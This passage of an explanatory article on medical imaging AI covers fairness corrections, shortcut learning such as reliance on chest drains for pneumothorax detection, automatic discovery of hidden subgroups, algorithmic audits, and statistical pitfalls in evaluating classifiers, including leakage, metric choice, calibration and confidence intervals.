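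In *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (November 2026), Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained 960 models to recognise skin cancer and glaucoma, an eye disease. Every fairness penalty they tried gave a better range of trade-offs between accuracy and equality than ordinary training.

They also showed that a network can give women and men the same average score while relying on different evidence for each. With a simple last layer, the score is a sum of contributions from individual features, so if one feature adds 0.3 more for women than for men and another adds 0.3 less, the differences cancel. Adding a penalty for such differences reduced unequal error rates by a further 9% to 39%, with little change in accuracy.

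The comparison gives the more elaborate methods an unfair advantage. Each combined penalty had 25 settings, each single penalty had five, and ordinary training apparently had one. The team judged the best trade-offs on test data, so methods with more settings had more chances of a lucky result. It also used test data to choose the models behind the 9% to 39% figures. Tan and colleagues' more cautious conclusion is better supported for now, though neither study tested chest X-rays.

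### Choosing which groups to balance

The results may be mixed partly because developers often balance the wrong groups. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built an example from *CheXpert* X-rays in which a model could use pacemakers as a shortcut for detecting effusion. In the training data, 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other had either both a pacemaker and an effusion or neither. In the test data, pacemakers and effusions were unrelated.

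The AUC of an ordinary network fell from 0.90 on data like its training set to 0.66 on the test data. The network also performed differently for women and men. Balancing the data by sex would not stop it from using pacemakers as a shortcut for detecting effusion, because a pacemaker would still predict effusion in both sexes. Grouping patients by both pacemaker and diagnosis weakens the shortcut by giving more weight to rare cases, such as effusion without a pacemaker.

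Alloula and colleagues tested four correction methods on these X-rays and on three non-medical datasets with the same structure. Balancing by sex, or by its counterpart in the other datasets, worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments. For resampling and GroupDRO, the average accuracy gap between these groups was 6.4 percentage points without correction and 7.2 after balancing by sex, a difference well within the noise. The gap fell to 3.2 points after balancing by pacemaker and diagnosis, and to 2.0 after including sex as well.

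The correction still helped when many of the group labels were wrong, but correcting for random groups usually did harm. Alloula and colleagues therefore suggest that developers who don't know the cause of a gap may do better to leave the model uncorrected while they investigate. The experiment covered only shortcuts that the team had created, so the team knew the cause of the gap. Outside the experiment, a developer may have no record of which patients have pacemakers.

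### Foundation models

An early test on chest X-rays gave discouraging results for foundation models, which might be expected to reduce these problems because their pretraining can cover more kinds of patient. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) describes the test, in which Ben Glocker's team at Imperial College London compared a foundation model with the team's own network on 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. The foundation model had been pretrained on more than 800,000 X-rays from India and the United States.

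The foundation model performed worse overall and had larger differences between groups. Compared with its average across groups, its performance was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women on "no finding", and 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients on effusion. The test covered only one foundation model, but it clearly illustrated Glocker's conclusion that "dataset size alone does not guarantee a better or fairer model".

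Vision-language models still perform unequally across groups, as the age gaps described earlier show. Tan and colleagues tested two older general-purpose models, CLIP and BLIP-2, on the skin images without further training. On HAM10000, their AUCs were only 0.52 and 0.39. A version of CLIP modified to reduce bias had a gap of 0.022, about half that of the ordinary skin network, but mainly because it could barely recognise cancer in either group (its AUC was 0.53).

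The team tested larger vision-language models only on non-medical photographs, because these models did not provide the probabilities needed to calculate an AUC for the skin images. Increasing a model's size usually raised its average accuracy but didn't consistently narrow the gaps. Between the 11-billion- and 90-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2, average accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.0%, while the average gap widened from 10.1 to 11.1 percentage points. The choice of model family usually made more difference than model size. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and results on everyday photographs are weak evidence of how current models would treat different groups of patients.

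## Failures inside a single label

Comparing results by age, sex or race won't reveal every group of patients for whom a classifier works badly. Patients with the same diagnosis also differ in ways that most datasets don't record, such as how large a tumour is or whether treatment has begun. A label has *hidden stratification* when it contains unlabelled subgroups on which the system performs differently. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers both solid tumours and fainter, subsolid ones. A network could find most of the solid tumours, miss many of the subsolid ones and still have good overall results.

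### How an average conceals a failure

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and most of them already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out.

| | Patients | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 800 | 760 | 95% |
| Without a chest drain | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 86% |

Overall sensitivity is the average of the two subgroups' sensitivities, weighted by their size:

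0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86

The classifier misses half of the patients without a drain, despite an overall sensitivity of 86%. Further development could make this worse without anyone noticing. If retraining raised sensitivity to 98% for patients with a drain and lowered it to 40% for those without one, overall sensitivity would rise slightly, to 86.4%, but the classifier would miss 20 more patients without a drain.

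The overall figure also holds only for this mix of patients. In an emergency department where 80% of patients with a pneumothorax haven't yet received a drain, the same classifier would find only 59% of cases.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that serious forms of a disease tend to be rarer than mild ones. The patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm most therefore often have the least influence on a model's average performance.

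### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Chest drains are also the best-known real example. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had a radiologist review the mistakes of a network that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. Many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then recorded which patients in the test set had a drain, and found one in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

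The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Oakden-Rayner's doctoral thesis, *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), reprints a fuller version of the study from 2020, which also gives sensitivities. At a specificity of 50%, the network detected 99% of cases with a drain and 85% of those without.

The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published result that the network was meant to reproduce. The weighted average of the two subgroup AUCs would be 0.91, however, so the overall and subgroup figures probably don't use exactly the same comparison images.

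A drain is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, so a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, but a treated one usually does little further harm, so the network worked best for the patients who needed it least. The drain is a shortcut that external validation might not expose, because patients at other hospitals get drains too.

Wrong labels may explain part of the gap. In the earlier visual check of ChestX-ray14, about 40% of the pneumothorax labels on images without a drain were wrong. If the same text-mined labels served as the reference standard here, they would have lowered the AUC. A network that ranked the true untreated cases with an AUC of 0.95 and the mislabelled patients no better than chance would score 0.77. The figure of 0.77 is therefore good evidence of a problem in the dataset, but a poor measure of how well the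 network could detect an untreated pneumothorax.

### Why some subgroups do worse

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues proposed four conditions that make a subgroup vulnerable: few examples, unreliable labels, faint visual signs, and the absence of a shortcut that helps with other cases. The 2020 version of their paper tested the first two on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday photographs in 20 categories, each containing five types of object. The network was trained to predict only the broad categories.

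When the team removed 75% of the dolphin pictures from the training set, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% for dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% for the whole category of marine mammals. When the team gave a quarter of the mountain pictures a random wrong label, accuracy fell from 90% to 73% for mountains, but only from 87% to 82% for their category.

Faint signs seem to matter in hip fractures. A network trained on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital had an AUC of 0.994. A radiologist sorted the 643 fractures in its test data by location and appearance.

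| Fractures | Cases | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 643 | 98.1% |
| Severely displaced | 228 | 99.6% |
| Cervical (through the neck of the thigh bone) | 81 | 91.1% |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% |

The network missed about four of the 38 subtle fractures. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 76% to 96%. Even so, the pattern is worrying, because a doctor can usually see a severely displaced fracture without help.

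The subgroups' AUCs did not differ significantly from the overall AUC, but the sensitivities for subtle and cervical fractures differed significantly from the overall sensitivity. A developer who reported only AUC, even for each subgroup, could have missed this difference. Subgroup results need to include sensitivity at the threshold the hospital will use.

The number of examples sometimes predicts performance poorly. In MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, metal implants were rarer and less accurately labelled than fractures. Yet a network trained to separate normal from abnormal X-rays had an AUC of 0.98 for implants, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Metal shows up clearly because it is denser than anything else in the image. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered the poor result for joint disease unlikely to matter clinically, since the condition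 is rarely urgent or unexpected.

### Three ways to look for hidden subgroups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three methods that developers can apply to the test set alone, without relabelling a much larger training set.

In *schema completion*, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images by subgroup, as the radiologist did with hip fractures. A professional body could agree on a standard list for each disease, so that developers all report the same subgroups. But this method can't detect failures in subgroups the experts left off the list. The list can also become too long to use if it has to cover every combination of disease type, severity and patient characteristic. A new treatment may also change how the disease looks and make the list out of date.

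Even existing labels often go unused. The 2020 version describes a well-known skin cancer study whose dataset distinguished more than 2,000 diagnoses but which published results only for the broadest categories. A study of head CT reported results by type of bleed but not by size or location.

In *error auditing*, a reviewer looks for patterns in the network's mistakes, which is how the chest drain problem was found. This takes less work than labelling every subgroup and can reveal unexpected problems. But the reviewer has to recognise the pattern. If a test set contains three cases of a dangerous variety of a disease and the network misses all three, they are easy to overlook among hundreds of other errors.

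The third method, *algorithmic measurement*, uses software to group similar images. The team took the embeddings of all test images with a given label and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to divide them into two clusters, then three, four and five. For each division, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 images whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart.

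For pneumothorax, only 17% of the images in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A reviewer comparing the clusters would probably notice the difference. The method failed on MURA, where implants appeared in 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from comparing them.

Clustering can separate a subgroup only if its embeddings differ from those of other patients, and a person still has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. Neither clustering nor a review of images can find subgroups that look the same on the scan, such as patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours that look alike.

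### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), which Oakden-Rayner co-wrote and included in the thesis, made these searches part of a wider safety procedure. The paper defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, and a *failure mode* as a tendency to make errors under particular conditions. It also counts a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it for a bad reason. Flagging a pneumothorax because of the chest drain would count as an error, since the same reasoning will fail on an untreated patient.

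Software and doctors make different mistakes, which is one reason for a separate procedure. Liu and colleagues attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, such as not searching the whole image or relaxing after finding one abnormality. A network doesn't stop searching halfway, but it may miss something a doctor would consider obvious. A system with the same overall sensitivity as a radiologist can therefore still harm different patients.

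The audit has five stages, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. The paper uses a hip fracture system as its worked example.

1. *Scoping.* The auditors define what the system is for and what effect it should have. The hip system detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone. A positive result leads to admission under an orthopaedic team and, if necessary, further imaging. The aims include shorter waits for admission and surgery, and fewer unnecessary scans.
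2. *Mapping.* They trace the patient's route before and after the system is involved, list important subgroups and possible sources of unusual images, and rank the known risks.
3. *Collecting evidence.* They gather descriptions of the data and the model, earlier test results and the system itself.
4. *Testing.* They examine false positives and false negatives, and measure performance in both standard patient groups and subgroups specific to the task, such as types of fracture. If possible, they also try to make the system fail on purpose.
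5. *Reflection.* They decide how to reduce the risks and share a report with the people affected.

The auditors rank risks using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique that gives each possible failure a priority number. Engineers usually calculate this number by multiplying ratings for how serious the failure is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. A missed subtle fracture might rank above a missed displaced one even if it were no more common, because the doctor is less likely to catch the mistake.

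Both developers and hospitals can carry out the audit. After finding a failure mode, a developer can retrain the network or change the threshold. A hospital usually can't alter the product, but it can require a doctor to check certain cases, restrict the system's use or withdraw it.

The ratings depend on judgement, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis has problems with reproducibility and completeness. They recommend using it to guide critical thinking, and say it can't establish whether a system is acceptable. This limit seems right, because the mapping stage has the same weakness as schema completion, in that people can rank only the risks they think of. Reviewing errors in the testing stage partly makes up for this.

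### Do other systems depend on the drain?

A commercial system has done much better on the chest drain test. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested a chest X-ray network on 2,557 examinations from clinics and hospitals in Australia and the United States. Three specialist chest radiologists supplied the reference standard by marking simple pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form in which pressure builds up in the chest.

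The AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax. The team then divided the cases by whether the patient had a drain, had fractures or removed ribs, had air under the skin, or was upright. Performance was statistically non-inferior in every subgroup. The team had set an AUC difference of 0.05 as the smallest that would matter clinically, so this result rules out a gap anywhere near the 0.17 found in the ChestX-ray14 network.

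The comparison was somewhat lenient because it set each subgroup's result against the whole test set, which includes that subgroup. Directly comparing patients with and without a drain would make any difference larger. The study may also not have been independent of the manufacturer. Several of its authors later wrote *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023), a related study whose first listed affiliation is Annalise.ai, the company that trained its product on I-MED's scans. However, Oakden-Rayner also co-authored the 2021 study, and its expert labels avoid the main weakness of the ChestX-ray14 test.

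Other evidence also suggests that networks can learn to detect a pneumothorax without relying on drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* left out every image with a drain, and both of its systems still had AUCs above 0.94.

Foundation models did much worse in a harder test. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) evaluated six medical and two general-purpose models on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. Each positive image came with an outline of the collapsed area, which let the team measure the size of the pneumothorax. They froze each model, trained a single new layer on its embeddings, then looked separately at the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces. This group had 595 cases, 457 with a drain and 138 without.

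The table shows results for six of the eight models. The last column gives sensitivity after fine-tuning, in which the team retrained the whole model instead of only the new layer.

| Model | AUC, all cases | Sensitivity, small with drain | Sensitivity, small without drain | Small without drain, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.964 | 94% | 48% | 59% |
| MedImageInsight | 0.958 | 97% | 50% | 72% |
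| CheXagent | 0.954 | 93% | 52% | 45% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.915 | 94% | 52% | 38% |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.877 | 84% | 50% | 47% |
| DINOv2 (general-purpose) | 0.870 | 84% | 58% | 50% |

With frozen features, all eight models detected 84% to 97% of the small pneumothoraces with a drain, but only 44% to 58% of those without. Li and colleagues describe the lower results as no better than random guessing, but a coin toss would also flag half of the people who don't have a pneumothorax, and networks with AUCs this high almost certainly flagged far fewer. Still, a system that misses half of the small untreated cases would falsely reassure doctors.

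Fine-tuning significantly improved only two models, Ark+ and MedImageInsight. Each of the five rounds of testing used about 28 of the 138 cases, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. The gap between images with and without a drain is much more reliable, because it appeared in every model and the comparison included only small pneumothoraces.

In the dataset, drains appeared in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and only 11% of the others, so a program that checked only for a drain would have a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 89% for pneumothorax.

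The team also had the models outline the pneumothorax and scored the results with the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 (no overlap with the correct outline) to 1 (a perfect match). With frozen features, no model scored above 0.28 on the small cases, with or without a drain. The models often gave the right diagnosis for patients with a drain but couldn't locate the trapped air, as one would expect if they had detected the drain. This is weaker evidence than the difference in sensitivity, because a small pneumothorax is hard to outline even when a model has detected it.

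These findings are compatible with those of Seah and colleagues, who tested one finished product and didn't report results by size. Together, the two sets of findings suggest that dependence on drains is avoidable but still common in models developers might start from. A hospital can't tell from a high overall AUC whether the model it has bought depends on drains.

### Discovering subgroups automatically

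A radiologist noticed the drain problem by chance. Automatic *subgroup discovery*, a more elaborate version of the clustering method above, is intended to find such problems in large datasets without subgroup labels. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) applied it to a network that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. They used CheXpert Plus, a version of *CheXpert* with much more information about the patients and images.

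The procedure has six steps:

1. The team trains the cardiomegaly network on 178,684 images and sets aside 22,263 for validation and 22,281 for testing.
2. A separate model computes an embedding of each validation image. The team used CLIP, which learned from ordinary photographs and captions, and so may pick up features that the cardiomegaly network ignores.
3. Software combines each embedding with the cardiomegaly network's score for that image and sorts the images into 15 clusters.
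4. It assigns each test image to the cluster it fits best, without using the correct diagnosis.
5. The team measures performance in each cluster and tests whether it differs from performance on all the other images.
6. They compare the recorded attributes of each cluster, such as age, X-ray view and other diseases, with those of the remaining images, to find out what its members have in common.

Step 3 uses a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the embeddings in each cluster as a cloud of points around a centre. It looks for the clusters that make the following sum as large as possible:

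Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) × P(zᵢ | j) × P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the share of images in cluster j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, and ŷᵢ is the cardiomegaly network's prediction for it. γ controls how strongly the predictions influence the clusters. If γ is 0, the software groups images only by appearance. As γ increases, the software is more likely to group images with similar predictions.

The team compared the 15 clusters with 17 groups based on recorded attributes, such as sex, age, race and X-ray view.

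| | Discovered clusters | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test images per group | 223 to 4,354 | 711 to 18,894 |
| Prevalence of cardiomegaly | 8% to 61% | 10% to 24% |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | 7 of 15 | 6 of 17 |

To check that the method can find a known problem, the team added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and a pattern of bright vertical lines, and made both more common in patients with cardiomegaly. The software had no information about the marks, but it produced separate clusters for images with neither mark, only the tag, only the lines, and both. Real subgroups are often much harder to see, so passing this test is a minimum requirement and doesn't prove that the method will find a subtle variety of a disease.

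### What the clusters can and cannot show

Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the clusters partly because the software used the network's own scores to form them, so the range is less alarming than it looks. If someone put all the images that the network flagged into one group and the rest into another, sensitivity would be 100% in the first and 0% in the second, no matter how good the network was. Clusters based partly on the scores have a milder form of this problem, which grouping by age or sex avoids.

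For example, the cluster with a sensitivity of 0.98 had a specificity of only 0.02, so the network flagged almost everyone in it. Bissoto and colleagues rank it as the worst cluster, with an accuracy of 61%. But 61% of its images showed cardiomegaly, so about 61% of the flags were correct. The overall figures imply that just under 60% of flags were correct in the whole test set, so a doctor would have no particular reason to distrust a flag in this cluster. The network's real weakness here was that it ranked patients within the cluster poorly (the AUC was 0.67), and even this is partly because the cluster groups patients with similar scores.

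*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that raising γ widened the accuracy gaps between clusters but, beyond a certain point, also made the clusters less coherent. A comparison with clusters based only on appearance would better show how much the recorded groups conceal.

Prevalence also affects accuracy. In one cluster, the network detected only 15% of cardiomegaly cases, but its accuracy was 91%, above the 87% for the whole test set. Few patients in this cluster had an enlarged heart, so the network was right most of the time by ruling out cardiomegaly. By contrast, among the skin images in the 2025 study, accuracy was only 5% in one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions. At least 680 of the roughly 700 errors must have been false alarms, so this result mainly concerns unnecessary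 follow-up, not missed cancers.

Small clusters give imprecise estimates. The lowest sensitivity, 0.10, has a margin of error of 0.10, which suggests that the cluster contained only about 35 images with cardiomegaly. Patients in this cluster were more often male and had a higher average body mass index. Bissoto and colleagues suggest referring patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. But across the whole test set, sensitivity was 0.48 for men and 0.47 for the most obese patients, about the same as for all patients. Referring all heavy men would therefore include many patients for whom the network works as well as usual, without necessarily catching those it misses.

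The rarest subgroups may never form their own cluster. With 15 clusters for more than 22,000 images, 20 patients with an unusual form of a disease would probably be scattered among larger groups. More clusters could help isolate them, but each would then contain too few cases to measure sensitivity.

A search through many clusters will also turn up some that look bad by chance. If a team ran 15 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of at least one false positive would be about 54%. To reduce this risk, Bissoto and colleagues required stronger evidence for each cluster, and formed the clusters on one set of images and tested them on another. Developers can also assign images to subgroups at random and measure how much performance still varies. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this with the everyday photographs, the variance between subgroups fell by 66%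 on average, so chance alone would produce about a third of the original variance.

The results for some clusters had no clear explanation. In one, the network detected only 22% of cases, but none of the recorded attributes was strongly associated with membership in the cluster. Two others contained many patients with tubes or other devices, yet their sensitivities were 39% and 15%. Poor labels are one possible reason. *CheXpert* labels come from radiology reports, so a low sensitivity may mean that the reports in that cluster were misread rather than that the network missed enlarged hearts. A radiologist would need to examine a sample of the images to tell which.

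The clusters also depend on the model that supplies the embeddings. When the team replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images, the performance gaps were similar but the clusters were different. Four of the 15 were associated with lung disease, up from none, and sensitivity was only 17% in a new cluster of older patients. The clusters are therefore better treated as leads to investigate than as natural types of patient.

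Developers can use clusters to improve a network before they fully understand what the clusters represent. Bissoto and colleagues' network performed poorly on one cluster that contained many patients with pacemakers. They retrained the network with GroupDRO, using membership of this cluster in place of pacemaker labels, and balanced accuracy on pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so this small improvement could easily be due to chance.

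Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, tested the idea more widely on skin images and mammograms. They compared models trained to perform equally well across clusters based on appearance with models trained to do so across demographic groups, such as those defined by age and sex. The clusters corresponded only weakly to those groups. Still, with the best fairness method, training on clusters reduced the average AUC gap between demographic groups from 0.082 to 0.067. With another method, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106. The team says the clustering needs to become more stable before others can reliably reproduce the results.

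Developers can avoid unexplained clusters by having software estimate attributes that doctors already understand. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, trained models to predict characteristics such as age group, X-ray view and image quality from the image, and corrected the predictions using a small set of patients with full records. A hospital could then learn that its system fails on blurred images, which is easier to act on than a failure in "cluster 6". However, people must choose the attributes in advance. This method would have missed chest drains if nobody had thought to include them, whereas clustering might have put the untreated patients together.

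## What a test set can and cannot establish

Every check described so far, including the search for subgroups on which the network fails, relies on scans that the developer set aside for testing. Even if those scans are labeled correctly, the result can be untrustworthy if the training data included scans from the same patients, or if there are too few test patients to support the claim. A large test set without this overlap can still mislead if the developer reports the wrong measure.

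### Leakage

Leakage occurs when information about the test cases reaches the model before the test, for example when scans of one patient end up in both the training and test sets. A brain MRI consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If developers randomly assign slices rather than patients to the two sets, a network can match a test slice to one from the same patient in the training set and output that patient's diagnosis.

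Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification using 2D convolutional neural networks*. They trained networks to recognise Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from single slices. Splitting by slice inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%, depending on the dataset. They also assigned diagnoses at random in one dataset, so there was nothing to learn. Splitting by slice still gave about 96% accuracy, while splitting by patient gave 50%, the same as guessing.

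Some leaks are harder to notice. A developer might use data from all the patients to select the image features that best separate ill from healthy people before dividing the data into training and test sets. The test patients have then influenced the model, even though it never trained on their scans.

Tuning on the test set also inflates results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a classifier on the same 500 images, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors were independent, the best version would score about 83% by chance. Versions of one network usually make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but developers often claim progress from a gain of a single percentage point.

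The standard protection is to set the test patients aside before any processing and use them once, at the end. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Only 65% of the classification papers and 76% of the segmentation papers, in which software outlines structures, used a test set.

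### Matching the measure to the task

AUC summarises performance over all possible thresholds, but a hospital uses only one. For a classifier that gives each patient either a high or a low score, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 70% | 98% | 0.84 |
| Classifier B | 98% | 70% | 0.84 |

Classifier A would suit a screening programme that can't follow up many false alarms, while classifier B would suit an emergency department where a missed case could be fatal. Comparing their AUCs wouldn't show which one to choose for either setting.

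For segmentation, the usual measure is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2 × overlap ÷ (size of the software's outline + size of the correct outline)

Large structures dominate the Dice score. Suppose a scan shows one tumour of 10,000 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and four small metastases of 50 voxels each. A program that outlines the tumour perfectly but misses all four metastases scores 0.99. A program that outlines all four metastases but covers only 9,000 voxels of the tumour scores 0.95. The first program ranks higher, although a doctor who relied on it might think the cancer had not spread.

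The same Dice formula heavily penalises small errors on small structures when each structure is scored individually. Missing one voxel of a four-voxel lesion lowers the score from 1 to 0.86, while the same error on the large tumour makes no visible difference.

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2024) worked with a consortium of more than 70 experts to develop *Metrics reloaded*, a framework for avoiding such mismatches. Developers start from the clinical question and decide whether their problem is classifying whole images, detecting objects, outlining regions or outlining each object separately. They then fill in a "problem fingerprint", which records details such as how small the structures are, how rare the disease is and whether one type of error is worse than another. Using the fingerprint, they follow decision trees to suitable measures and a description of each measure's pitfalls.

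If a doctor needs to detect whether cancer has spread, developers should report the share of lesions the software finds and the number of false alarms per scan. If the doctor is planning radiotherapy for the main tumour, what matters is how much the software's outline overlaps the tumour and how far its edge is from the true edge, since a misplaced edge can expose healthy tissue to radiation. Clinicians and patients have to judge how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one metastasis, because the framework can't determine this.

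### Calibration and prevalence

To check a classifier's calibration, developers sort patients into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of its patients who are ill. Calibration is separate from ranking. A classifier that gave every patient a score equal to the prevalence would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5.

Calibration fails when prevalence changes because a risk combines the evidence in the scan with how common the disease was in the training data. Expressing risks as odds (the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease) makes the correction simple:

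new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new site ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

Suppose a classifier trained at 10% prevalence estimates a patient's risk at 50%, or odds of 1. At a screening clinic with 1% prevalence, the correct odds for the same scan are 1 × (1/99) ÷ (1/9) = 1/11, a risk of about 8%. A doctor who relied on the 50% estimate would overestimate the risk sixfold.

The correction doesn't change how patients are ranked, so AUC stays the same and a developer who monitors only AUC will miss the problem. The formula also holds only if the disease looks the same at both sites. If the clinic sees earlier and fainter disease, adjusting for prevalence isn't enough, and the hospital needs labelled scans of its own patients to recalibrate the scores.

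### How many cases are enough

A sensitivity of 90% means much more if it comes from 500 patients than from 50. A 95% confidence interval expresses the difference. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For proportions, the Wilson interval works well even with few cases:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured proportion, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If a classifier detects 45 of 50 cases, p is 0.90 and the formula gives (0.938 ± 0.092) ÷ 1.077, or a range of about 0.79 to 0.96. If it detects 450 of 500, the range is about 0.87 to 0.92, which is still about a third as wide despite ten times as many cases.

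For sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease. A test set of 5,000 people with 10% prevalence contains 500 such patients, and a group that makes up a tenth of them contributes 50. The two ranges above could therefore come from the same test, one for all patients and the other for the smaller group. The classifier's true miss rate in that group might be one in five, twice the overall rate, without the test revealing it. Even a perfect result is weak evidence in a very small group, since detecting 10 of 10 cases gives a range of 0.72 to 1.

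Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, calculated how badly a subgroup could do without affecting the overall figure. The worst case is that every missed patient belongs to it:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ subgroup's share of cases

A model can have an overall sensitivity of 90% and still miss most of the cases in a small group. If the group has 14% of the cases, the model's sensitivity for that group could be as low as 29%. If it has less than 10%, the sensitivity could be zero. These are the lowest possible values, not estimates.

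Walston and colleagues estimated that developers need about 140 ill patients of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% sensitivity in one sex and 85% in the other. At 10% prevalence, that means about 1,400 patients of each sex. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many. A tuberculosis study they used as an example had 132 cases in total.

When a test covers several subgroups, one may score low by chance. If a classifier has a true sensitivity of 90% in ten separate groups of 50 cases each, the worst group will typically score about 84%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that all ten intervals contain the true values has to make each interval wider. For a group in which the classifier detects 45 of 50 cases, the interval is then about 72% to 97%. Naming the most important subgroups before the test reduces the problem, because fewer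 comparisons need this correction.

All these calculations assume independent cases. Five X-rays of one patient contain less information than X-rays of five patients, so treating each image as a separate case makes the confidence interval too narrow. Developers can avoid this by bootstrapping by patient, which means repeatedly drawing random samples of patients from the test set, with all their images, and recording how much the result varies. The resulting interval still doesn't account for leakage, shortcuts or a change of hospital.

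### Claims of better performance

Researchers often publish results without confidence intervals. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence intervals uncovered*, checked all 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. Only one reported confidence intervals, and more than half gave no measure of variability.

The team found that it could estimate the unreported variability from the average Dice score, and reconstructed confidence intervals for 77 papers. The median interval for the best method was 0.03 wide, while its median lead over the second-best method was 0.01. In 65% of the papers, the second-best method's average fell inside the best method's interval.

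When two classifiers are scored on the same scans, the evidence that one is better depends on how often they disagree, as well as on the difference in their accuracy. Suppose a new classifier is right on five more images out of 500, so its accuracy is 0.01 higher. If the two disagreed on 45 images and the new one was right on 25 of them, a result at least that good would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. If they disagreed on only five images and the new one was right on all of them, the probability of that happening by chance would be only 3%.

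The 2025 study by Christodoulou and colleagues took this agreement into account. It covered 347 papers, more than 80% of which claimed that a new method outperformed earlier ones. The team calculated the probability that each paper's top method was not really better than its closest rival.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that tested statistical significance | 13% | 10% |
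| Median size of test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Papers with over 5% probability of a false claim | 86% | 53% |
| Papers with over 30% probability of a false claim | 58% | 25% |

Many of the new methods may be slightly better, but the papers don't provide enough evidence to tell, so the figure of 86% isn't the share of claims that are false. Papers rarely report agreement, so the calculation relies on estimates from other datasets, but the conclusion held when the team varied those estimates. A typical classification paper would need a test set at least eight times as large, or about 4,000 images, to support a lead of 0.01.

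A small improvement may not matter to patients even if it is real. A team can decide in advance how large an improvement would be worth having, then test whether the new method's improvement exceeds that threshold.

### Later patients and other hospitals

Developers can draw test patients from three places, each of which gives a different kind of evidence.

| Validation | Test patients | Problems it can reveal |
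|---|---|---|
| Internal | Held-out patients from the same dataset | Memorised training images |
| Temporal | Patients seen later at the same hospital | Changes in patients, equipment or practice over time |
| External | Patients at hospitals that supplied no training data | Features that work only at the original hospitals |

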